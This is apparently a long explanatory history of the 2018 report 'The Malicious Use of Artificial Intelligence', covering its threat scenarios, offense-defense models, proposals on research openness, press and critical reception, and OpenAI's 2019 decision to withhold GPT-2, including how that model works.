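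In the scenario for this domain, a cleaning robot enters the car park of a government ministry in Berlin at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own robots, follows them inside and spends the next morning sweeping corridors with them. When it recognises the finance minister, it moves towards her and explodes. The police trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid cash, but cannot trace it any further. The attacker needs no accomplice inside the building and never goes near the victim, so the scenario combines targeting, distance and an attack that is hard to trace.

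Governments could intervene at several points. DJI alone had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so rules for manufacturers, such as requiring drones to resist hacking and tampering, could cover most consumer drones. Many countries already required drone owners to register, and some drones had software that kept them away from airports. Police and security services could also watch for people trying to obtain explosives. Diplomats were discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but the report predicted that important states would oppose a strong ban and said that a treaty was unlikely to stop terrorists.

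The last resort was to stop a drone in flight. The American military had tested nets and lasers, but such defences were expensive, and a defender loses money if each shot costs much more than the drone it brings down. They may be affordable for an airport or a military base, but not for a busy shopping street. The report therefore predicted a period in which attacking with robots would be easier than defending against them.

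### Political security

The report's political concerns were surveillance, persuasion and forgery. Governments could already gather data on most of their citizens, but many authoritarian governments found it too expensive to use, because somebody had to watch the video and read the messages. AI can pick out the few minutes of video that matter, or work out from a network of contacts who leads a protest movement. It can also help a propagandist write a different message for each kind of voter, and help a forger produce a video of a politician saying something appalling.

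The report had less evidence about swaying public opinion than the confident tone of some of its scenarios suggests. Automated social media accounts seem to have been used to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 American election, but people controlled many of these accounts directly and the rest used very simple automation. The report acknowledged that nobody knew how much the accounts changed anyone's mind. It also cited an experiment in which Facebook altered what more than half a million users saw in order to change the emotional tone of what they wrote. The tone did change, but only modestly.

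Deepfakes were stronger evidence about forgery. Large numbers of them appeared on Reddit, a discussion website, in late 2017, and some looked realistic. The forums clearly labelled them as fictitious, so they showed that the technique had spread to the public, but not that a fake could deceive a country. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued that recording and authentication were still ahead of forgery in early 2018, but expected this to change. It added that convincing forgeries would also help guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Even forgeries that persuade nobody may reduce people's trust in what they see, which helps rulers who want to dictate what counts as true.

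In the political scenario, a man called Avinash grows angry about corruption, writes long complaints online, and buys smoke bombs for the end of a speech and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes to his office because a "predictive civil disruption system" has marked him as a threat. When he objects, the officer tells him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy. But a system that accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a country has ten million adults, 100 of whom are planning violence, and the system judges 99.9% of each group correctly. It will find nearly all of the 100, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

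For democracies, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses software that detects forgeries, cameras and files that can prove a recording is genuine, and action by the big online platforms. Reddit and other sites had begun to remove deepfakes, and according to the report this had probably slowed their spread at least a little. None of these measures helps much against a government that runs the surveillance itself. The report calls that "an even more daunting challenge" and offers no solution.

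### Attack and defence after five years

Near the end of the report, Brundage and colleagues considered how attack and defence might balance in the medium term, at least five years away. By then, attackers would widely use AI and defenders would have responded, but both sides would still need people. They thought no one could predict this balance with confidence, but they expected misuse to grow as AI spread through society, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks once these became hard to do without.

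How much the threat grew would depend partly on how easily attackers could get powerful systems. The report predicted that developers and governments would increasingly limit access, so its proposals on openness matter to the forecast. But it argued that keeping code secret probably wouldn't stop everyone, because a well-funded attacker could steal it. Secrecy would do more to hinder attackers with little money or skill.

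*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that defences would probably prevail where the solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the interests of whoever had to provide it. For example, a software company has a strong incentive to use AI to find its own flaws before criminals do. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and can pay for protection, so the report concluded that the most destructive attacks, such as one on a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons facility, were the least likely.

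The report claimed that people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers would be from hacking. It offered little direct argument for this, but other parts of the report supply some reasons. Even security experts fall for well-targeted phishing messages, and people still fall for investment frauds that almost everyone has heard of. A company can fix a flaw in a program once and send the fix to every copy, but it can't do the same for people who trust a familiar voice on the telephone.

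A spam filter doesn't make people better at recognizing manipulation, but it protects them by removing messages before they see them. So a manipulator who has to go through a well-defended service may find people harder to reach in practice than in theory. The report's pessimism therefore applies best where messages don't pass through such a service, or where the company or government that runs it is doing the manipulating.

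*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that poorer victims would be the most exposed, including small businesses, poor countries, and individuals and companies that are slow to adopt new technology. These groups cannot design their own defences, so protection has to be built into products they already use or sold at a very low price. Large technology companies could provide it, but this would give them still more data and power. Charities and governments could help too. Mozilla gives away its Firefox browser, for example, and the British and Canadian intelligence agencies had each released a security tool to the public.

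Money is only part of the difficulty, because the people harmed by poor security may be unable to fix it. Customers suffer when a company loses their personal data, but they have no say over how it protects its computers. When criminals take over thousands of badly secured cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic, the website's owner is harmed by a weakness in someone else's cameras. The report suggested that regulation might be necessary to make the people who can fix such problems bear more of the losses.

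Later writing has supported the argument about poorer victims. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind the best-defended firms, and notes that there are more weaknesses than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If that is right, many organisations have been safe only because no criminal had time to attack them. AI that saves criminals time would remove that protection even if it never found a new kind of flaw.

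### Whether cheaper attacks mean more harm

Cheaper attacks lead to more harm only if defenders fail to keep up, and defenders can use AI too. In March 2018, a few weeks after the report came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that defenders might gain more from AI than attackers. Schneier (2018) called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defence level with attack. He thought that attack had long had the advantage on the internet, where computers could already launch attacks in milliseconds and infect millions of machines, and that the balance would shift as computers took over work that only people had been able to do. He added that many of his details would probably turn out to be wrong.

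Two of the report's authors later examined the question with a mathematical model. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both get better at finding software flaws. They imagined a system with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so on average the attacker is left with

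A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a system with 100 flaws and let both sides improve at the same rate:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and the defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Once both can find most of the flaws, the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker discovers, so better tools help the defender. Better tools can therefore make a system more dangerous for some years and safer afterwards. The report's conditional forecast may be right about the early years even if Schneier is right about the later ones.

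The result depends on the generous assumptions that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that every repair takes effect at once. In reality, a repair protects only the people who install it, and the owners of old phones in the WannaLaugh scenario might never receive one. But Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that if attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. They concluded that the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous.

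The model also covers only some kinds of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defenders might eventually gain the advantage against drone swarms if they could fill the air around a target with their own drones, but they were far from certain. They left phishing for future work. Their reasoning seems hard to apply there because it relies on a fixed number of flaws that a defender can close one by one, whereas someone who has learned to recognise a fake message from the bank may still believe one from a cousin.

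Defenders can also limit the damage of attacks that succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender can spend money on finding weaknesses or on responding faster after a break-in. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan is to put all the extra money into response. Compared with a defender who can invest only in finding weaknesses, this cuts the expected time that the attacker controls the system from 0.79 to 0.30 units and lowers the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost somewhat more, both defenders have a 58% chance of a break-in, but the one who can respond faster loses control for less than half as long. These results depend on numbers chosen for the model, but they show that the number of attacks, or even of successful attacks,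 can be a poor measure of harm. A faster response helps less against a bomb or a forged video that millions of people have already watched.

The evidence has not settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as open because tools that find software flaws can help both, although it cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that defining a single offense-defense balance is feasible or even desirable, because people use the term for different things, including how much damage attacks do, how hard they are and how likely anyone is to start one. The WannaLaugh scenario illustrates the difficulty, since the same tools make large companies safer but leave the owners of old phones worse off.

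## The report's proposals on publishing research, and their reception

Brundage and colleagues followed their survey of attacks with four recommendations and four areas for further research. One area was openness, meaning how much of their work AI researchers should publish. The authors mainly wanted to point out ideas worth studying, since detailed proposals might prove unworkable, and they phrased most of their discussion of publishing as questions.

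### The four recommendations

Participants at the Oxford workshop had worried about a vicious circle. Policymakers who understood little about AI might write bad rules. Researchers might avoid the whole subject of misuse, for fear that it would give their field a bad name, cost them funding or bring on regulation too early. The first two recommendations were meant to prevent this:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should not hold up research unless the benefits are likely to justify it.
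2. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the people affected when they can foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow methods from subjects with more experience of dual-use problems. The authors' example was red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find the weaknesses.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, national security experts and the general public.

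None of these proposals calls for keeping research secret. The research areas went further, covering not only openness but also lessons from computer security, a "culture of responsibility" among researchers, and new technology and laws. The authors asked, for example, whether whistleblowers in AI needed protection, whether governments could track the world's computing hardware, and whether the law should require programs to identify themselves when they talk to people.

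### Openness as a scale

AI researchers who held back results in 2018 usually did so to protect intellectual property or to stop a rival from beating them to the next result. Brundage and colleagues asked whether security might sometimes also be a good reason to delay a paper or not publish it at all.

They pointed out that researchers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. A diagram in an appendix shows openness as a scale. As researchers share more, other people need less skill to reproduce the result. Voice imitation shows how this works:

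| What the researchers share | What someone else still has to do |
|---|---|
| A vague description of the achievement | Find a method, write the program, collect recordings and train a model |
| Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps | Write the program, collect recordings and train a model |
| Source code, trained models and tutorials | Follow the instructions and find a recording of the victim |

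The authors gave voice imitation as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. A company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer it as a service. But the authors also saw a case for openness, because security researchers could use the same software to test whether, for example, a bank's staff would fall for an imitated voice.

Some research groups were already compromising between full publication and secrecy. Some published their code but not the settings that made it work well, and others described everything except one important step in preparing the data. A reader with enough skill and time could fill such a gap, but a casual criminal might give up.

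The diagram is a little too simple in putting source code and trained models at the same point, since only the trained model saves other people the cost of training. The authors mention computing power in the text beside the diagram and suspect that openness may have more than one dimension. For a model that is very expensive to train, the choice between releasing the code and the weights could matter more than any other choice on the scale.

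Sharing less also hinders legitimate work, because it blocks a student who cannot afford to retrain a model as well as a fraudster who cannot. The scale measures how hard a result is to reproduce and does not account for who will try.

### Four options for sharing less

The report proposed pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available and use the answer to decide how much to release. Computer security researchers already did something similar. They often published a proof of concept showing that a flaw exists rather than a finished tool for exploiting it, and leading conferences included such considerations in their submission criteria.

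Brundage and colleagues suggested that review before publication start with research on digital security and on ways to fool AI systems, but they also asked whether it would be premature while few critical systems used AI. The loss to science might be small if reviewers restricted only a handful of papers, as in biology, but the field would need new institutions if restrictions became common. One possibility was a body that would hold back a paper until somebody had developed a defence, and record who had made the discovery first so that the researchers kept the credit.

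Under **central access licensing**, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers use it remotely. Companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way. The developer can limit how fast anyone uses the service and can forbid harmful uses in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action.

It could also make large attacks less profitable. If a provider added a $4 charge to each of the $1 messages in the phishing example above, a victim would have to be worth at least $50, instead of $10, for an attack to break even. The authors compared this to an old proposal to discourage spam by making the sender's computer do a little work for every email, and cited a published criticism of that idea. One difficulty is that honest customers would have to pay the $4 too.

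Central access also has weaknesses that a higher price would not fix. An attacker may be able to copy the model by sending the service many questions and studying the answers. The provider may not be able to tell a malicious request from an innocent one, since a polite email asking someone to pay an invoice looks much the same in either case. The arrangement also works only while outsiders cannot build an equivalent model themselves.

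The provider, or someone it employs, might also misuse the model. Some workshop participants thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The report mentions this view but largely leaves the matter aside as outside its scope.

**Sharing within trusted groups.** Researchers could give a dangerous result only to organisations that met conditions such as good security and agreement to random inspections. A program that finds software flaws, for instance, might go to companies that would use it to repair their products. Businesses already exchanged information about cyberattacks through similar groups. If the members concluded that a result was harmless, they would publish it.

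Sharing research only with trusted organisations would keep some of the benefit of having many people check the work. But somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and the bird flu dispute had shown how hard it is to set up such a system after the dangerous research exists. The authors wondered whether an incentive, such as shared computers for certain experiments, would persuade organisations to join.

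**Lessons from other dual-use fields.** Chemistry, biology, nuclear technology and cryptography had rules or customs for handling dangerous knowledge. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California supported a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and started research on how to contain the modified organisms safely.

The authors thought that cryptography was the closest match to AI. Both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments had struggled to control encryption and network security tools through export rules such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between exporting countries. The authors warned that AI policy should avoid that path or follow it "very cautiously".

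### What the authors warned against

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that openness has clear benefits. It lets researchers build on each other's work, encourages them to collaborate and helps useful methods spread to many applications. Any restriction would have to take account of the loss of these benefits.

They also doubted that restrictions on code would fully work. Besides the danger of theft, they expected some researchers not to comply. Even against less capable attackers, they wanted to combine restrictions with better security and more awareness among policymakers.

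The report's most pointed warning was that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" to reduce openness more than necessary. A company that keeps a model secret to stay ahead of its competitors can easily claim to be protecting the public, and outsiders may be unable to check. The report called for anyone who adopted new publication rules to explain the reasons in public, and it cited the debate over research that makes viruses more dangerous as a healthy example.

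Stating reasons publicly is only a partial safeguard, though. A laboratory may be unable to explain exactly why a result is dangerous without revealing part of it, and a company can have both motives at once.

### The press and Parliament

The report got a good deal of attention when it came out in February 2018, much of it alarmed. Gizmodo ran the headline *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. In *Wired*'s *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Simonite (2018) described an "unpleasant and sometimes lurid laundry list" of malicious uses and stressed the moral burden on researchers. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mostly repeated the press release. It called the authors "26 security experts", although many of them had come to the subject from research on long-term AI risk.

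The ideas about publishing were easy to miss in this coverage. The University of Cambridge's press release mentioned them in one phrase in a list of possible measures. Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018) listed the four recommendations without mentioning openness. Its headline, which described experts calling for AI regulation, overstated the report's support for new laws.

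*AI in the UK*, which a House of Lords select committee published on 16 April 2018, takes up the question of publication in a section on criminal misuse. The section does not cite the February report, but it draws on some of the same institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which had sent in evidence about automated spear phishing. When the committee visited Cambridge, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that AI researchers were often naive about how others might apply their work, and suggested that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished.

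The committee gave no calculation behind the 1%, so the figure probably just means "very little". Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, agreed that researchers had a duty to prevent obvious misuse but preferred guidelines to firm rules. He compared AI with 3D printing, which can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed with Briers and pointed to bug bounties, the rewards software companies pay people who report flaws privately.

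In the end the committee did not recommend any limit on publication. It wanted universities and research councils to fund AI researchers only if they showed how others might misuse the work and what they would do to prevent it. This would make researchers think about misuse before starting the research, when changing course is easier. But the requirement would not apply to companies that paid for their own research, and companies did much of the most advanced work.

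The UK Government replied in June that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, agreed with the recommendation. The funder already considered ethical issues when it reviewed applications, and said these reviews would take account of concerns about AI. So the recommendation changed little, at least at first.

### Critics

The day after the report's release, a blog post called *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) complained that the report had not measured risk. The writer explained that security professionals multiply the probability of an event by the damage it would do, whereas the report repeatedly called things "plausible" without going further. Disasters are easy to imagine, the writer argued, so estimates of risk are needed to show which ones deserve attention first.

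The authors could reply that nobody had good figures for attacks that had not happened, and that invented probabilities would have given a false impression of precision. They had also recommended mock attacks and better forecasting, which might have supplied some real figures. The criticism is still serious for the proposals on openness, because anyone reviewing a paper before publication has to compare the chance and size of the harm with the benefit to other researchers. The report lists questions for the reviewer but provides no method for answering them.

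The same writer thought the report might add to the hype about AI, and suspected academics of asking for more research money. The authors did write that extra funding would help, but none of their four recommendations includes it.

In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, the *Observer* columnist Kenan Malik (2018) welcomed the report's attention to existing technology instead of superintelligent machines, but thought it blamed technology for problems with other causes. If a cleaning robot could carry a bomb up to a minister, he argued, so could a person, and the real failure would be that nobody had checked the building for explosives. He added that terrorists had lately done more harm by driving cars into crowds than with advanced weapons. On fake videos, he said that people had become more sceptical of pictures after thirty years of Photoshop. He thought false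 stories spread because society had fragmented and people accepted whatever suited their view of the world.

Malik is right about the explosives, and his advice would make a ministry safer from attacks by both robots and people. But the likelihood of death or prison deters most people from carrying a bomb to a minister, while the robot's owner may never be caught. The Photoshop comparison is also not very reassuring, because people who learn to distrust video may distrust genuine recordings too, as the report had warned.

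Malik also worried about the remedies. To make AI safe, people might come to accept more state surveillance or let a select few individuals and institutions control certain research findings, and he asked whether that would be a kind of dystopia too. Control by a select few is the strongest objection to sharing within trusted groups, because the members would gain an advantage over everyone else and have a say in who else could join.

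Brundage and colleagues had raised the idea as a question, and proposed that the group should publish whatever turned out to be safe. Central access would also let the public use a system without getting its code. But the problem would remain, since a few organisations would still decide what everyone else could have. Phrasing the idea as a question does not fully answer this criticism either, because elsewhere in the report the authors called for experiments with new openness models "where appropriate" and said that their recommendations could be acted on at once.

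The report could also be criticised for concentrating on criminals and terrorists and being too lenient on powerful organisations. Malik remarked that the drones killing people at the time were mainly doing so in the name of the "war on terror". The authors had discussed surveillance by authoritarian governments at length, and had asked how a customer could tell whether an AI provider was malicious. But limits on publication do not restrain a government or company that develops a system for its own use. The report offered even less to people rejected by a biased hiring program, because bias was outside its scope. That scope was reasonable for a single report, but a government should set its priorities more broadly.

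Alan Smeaton, who directed a data analytics centre at Dublin City University, told Silicon Republic that the report was valuable and timely. But he thought regulating the uses of AI was impossible, because nobody could anticipate what people would do with a new technology. He would have liked the report to separate what the law could control from what it could not, particularly in the use of personal data, which the European Union was about to regulate more strictly.

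His point about prediction is strongest against pre-publication review, because reviewers must decide before anyone has used the system. Some uses are easy to foresee, though, such as those of software that imitates voices. Developers who provide central access don't need to predict as much, because they can watch what customers do and change the rules, which they can't do once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

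The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the best-known digital rights groups, helped write the report, although such groups might have been expected to object to any limit on openness. The EFF announced that it was co-releasing the report and said it was especially worried about running important AI systems on insecure computers. Its announcement did not mention restrictions on publishing. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* took the EFF's involvement as an admission that making everything open by default was too simple. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the co-authors disagreed about a lot and had committed themselves only to exploring the alternatives.

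### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018, two months after the report, OpenAI published a Charter of principles for developing artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use its influence for everyone's benefit and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". To help prevent the kind of race that Bostrom had feared, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building such a system before OpenAI did.

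The Charter also changed OpenAI's position on publishing. The 2015 founding announcement had made no exception for dangerous work. The Charter says that OpenAI still publishes most of its AI research, but expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and will make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had favoured much the same combination.

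The February report and OpenAI's Charter probably grew out of the same conversations, rather than the Charter resulting from the report. Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy it had refined over two years, with advice from people inside and outside the organisation, and its old mission page had already mentioned withholding technology for safety reasons.

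The Charter left out most of what outsiders would need to judge a decision to withhold work. It did not define a security concern, say who would decide, or commit OpenAI to publishing the reasons. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" for its mission, and a laboratory that needs a lot of money has commercial as well as public-spirited reasons for secrecy, although OpenAI promised to minimise conflicts of interest. When it withheld GPT-2 ten months later, outsiders had to work out how much weight to give each kind of reason.

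## GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it, February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post on 14 February 2019 that also explained why it was withholding the full model. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of GPT, a 2018 language model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Other researchers already knew the method, but OpenAI was worried because GPT-2 wrote longer and more coherent passages than earlier language models had.

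### Predicting the next word

GPT-2 reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

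p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, sₙ is the last, and the upright bar means "given". Training makes real text as probable as possible under the model, which amounts to minimising the average penalty

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave that token only 1%, the penalty is 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

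GPT-2 makes its predictions with a transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the most relevant earlier tokens to each token's list. In "Mary went home because she was tired", for example, attention can connect "she" with "Mary". After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT, which helps it stay on topic.

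OpenAI wanted varied training text of decent quality, so it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It included a page only if the link had at least three "karma", a score that roughly measures other users' approval. The researchers removed duplicates, and they also removed Wikipedia pages because many language tests draw on them. This left about 8 million pages, or 40 GB of text.

A model needs more than grammar to predict such text well. Some pages contain bits of translation, such as a perfume critic's remark that the word sounds better in French as "parfum". Others end with "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", and a summary. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 would produce a rough summary of a news article if they added "TL;DR:" to the end, although nobody had trained it to summarise. Without that hint, its score on the summarising test fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

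### Sampling

GPT-2 generates text from a prompt. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it always picks the most likely token, the text tends to repeat itself. If it draws at random from the whole vocabulary, it will eventually pick one of the thousands of unlikely tokens, and one odd word can disrupt all the text that follows.

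OpenAI used a compromise called top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the k likeliest. Suppose k is 3 and the three likeliest tokens have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 70%, so the model divides each by 0.7 and picks one of the tokens, with chances of about 57%, 29% and 14%. The sample texts in the paper use a k of 40. Because the draw is random, the same prompt produces a different text each time, and a user who dislikes one version can ask for another.

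### Sizes and scores

OpenAI trained four versions. The paper uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest, but people soon used it for all four. OpenAI later said that an error had made its first parameter counts wrong. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the release, give the corrected figures:

| Parameters as first announced | Corrected figure | Layers | Score on LAMBADA | In February 2019 |
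|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 46.0% | Released |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 55.5% | Withheld |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 60.1% | Withheld |
| 1,542 million | About 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.2% | Withheld |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. The best earlier system had scored 59.2%, and people score above 95%. GPT-2 scored only 52.7% at first, and it often erred by choosing a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. Radford and colleagues then ruled out very common words such as "the", which raised the score to a record 63.2%. A different restriction had helped the previous record-holder, which could choose only words that had already appeared in the passage.

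On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against a previous best of 63.7%. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". People get more than 92% right, and guessing would get about half right. The test has only 273 questions, so the seven-point improvement amounts to about 19 more correct answers.

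GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight language-modelling datasets OpenAI tested, without being trained specifically on any of them. Radford and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers from the web. When they removed every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with the training text, its score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

GPT-2 did much worse at most practical tasks. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30% to 50% for systems that could look up documents. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The paper called this performance "far from use-able" for practical applications. Better translation and question-answering systems already existed in February 2019, so the case for withholding GPT-2 depended almost entirely on how well it wrote.

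### The unicorns

The best-known example of GPT-2's writing began with a prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which follows the GPT-2 decision closely, reproduces part of the result. GPT-2 continued the story as a news report, naming the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and introducing Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who had come across the valley with several companions. The prompt mentioned neither Pérez nor La Paz, but both suit a story set in the Andes. GPT-2 also contradicted itself, describing the unicorns as "four-horned" a sentence after mentioning their distinctive horn.

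Another sample was closer to the misuse OpenAI had in mind. The technology site The Next Web quotes a prompt about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 continued the story in the flat style of a news agency, adding a railway line, a university research site and a statement from an energy secretary called Tom Hicks. There had been no theft, and the United States had no energy secretary of that name.

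In a footnote to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen the samples by hand, although it thought they were fairly typical. The announcement reports that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. It did worse on technical or obscure subjects. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, or described fires burning under water.

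Factual errors were harder to spot. In one of the technical paper's samples, which were not selected for quality, GPT-2 continues an encyclopedia article about medieval Spain. The text gives the correct date, 1492, for the end of Muslim rule in Granada, but it also describes a battle that never happened, won by a "Ferdinand IX" at Poitiers in 1189. A propagandist might not care about such mistakes, but a criminal imitating someone's colleague would have to read each message before sending it. GPT-2 would therefore have saved some, but not nearly all, of the labour in the 2018 report's phishing example.

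The model also responded to hateful prompts with more hateful text. When James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, gave it an antisemitic prompt, it produced a conspiracy theory and cited an invented book by Joseph Goebbels as evidence (Vincent, 2019, *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*).

### How OpenAI reached its decision

Shevlane interviewed several people at OpenAI and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior employee, told him that staff had spent much of 2018 trying out early versions of the model. What they saw worried some of them. Cameron remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Another employee mentioned the recent misinformation on Facebook.

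The model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken so that they would not overestimate the model, and the samples made them more worried.

Competition also affected the decision. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related system, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google might soon have something similar and would not draw attention to the dangers, so they wanted to raise the subject first.

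OpenAI also wanted to set an example. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", because it would show that a laboratory could depart from the usual practice. He expected AI to keep improving fast, and thought that if laboratories did not start to change their publication habits while this still looked like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. Brundage had argued similarly in 2018 about using nearer-term problems to set a precedent.

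Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, recalls in his newsletter (*Import AI 375*, 2024) that the company was then starting to study how models improve as they grow. When he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also thought about the larger models that would follow it. They had reason to, because each larger version of GPT-2 scored higher on the LAMBADA benchmark than the last.

Both men gave these accounts after the event and had reason to present the decision as thoughtful. But the accounts agree, and the symbolic motive doesn't make OpenAI look especially good, since it means the danger of GPT-2 was only part of the reason for withholding it. The accounts also help explain why OpenAI acted on fairly thin evidence. If the decision was partly a rehearsal, OpenAI did not have to be sure that GPT-2 was dangerous.

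### The announcement

In the announcement, OpenAI listed four ways in which people might misuse models like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

It also listed four benefits: writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition. It argued that the new results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, meant that fake content and disinformation campaigns were getting cheaper. It said the public would have to become more sceptical of text, as it was already learning to be with images.

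OpenAI released the smallest model, the code for generating text with it and the technical paper. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code. The licence for the small model let people do almost anything with it. OpenAI added a request that they use GPT-2 responsibly and make clear when they had used it to generate text, but Shevlane found no sign that the company tried to enforce the request.

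The paper still described the network, the size of each version and how to collect the pages from Reddit, and OpenAI admitted in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own copy. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) calculated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that renting enough computers to train the model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. The cost and delay were enough to stop a malicious teenager, but not a government or a well-funded company.

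OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, but the comparison is loose because GPT-2, unlike the Domain Name System in 2008, had no flaw to repair. The delay could help only if people used the time to prepare, for example by learning to recognise machine-written text or by agreeing on rules for later models.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but believed that researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas. It quoted the sentence in its Charter about publishing less for reasons of safety and security, and said GPT-2 might be the early beginnings of such concerns. It acknowledged that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research, so nobody could control them without slowing the whole field. It asked governments to track the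 spread and effects of AI more systematically, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

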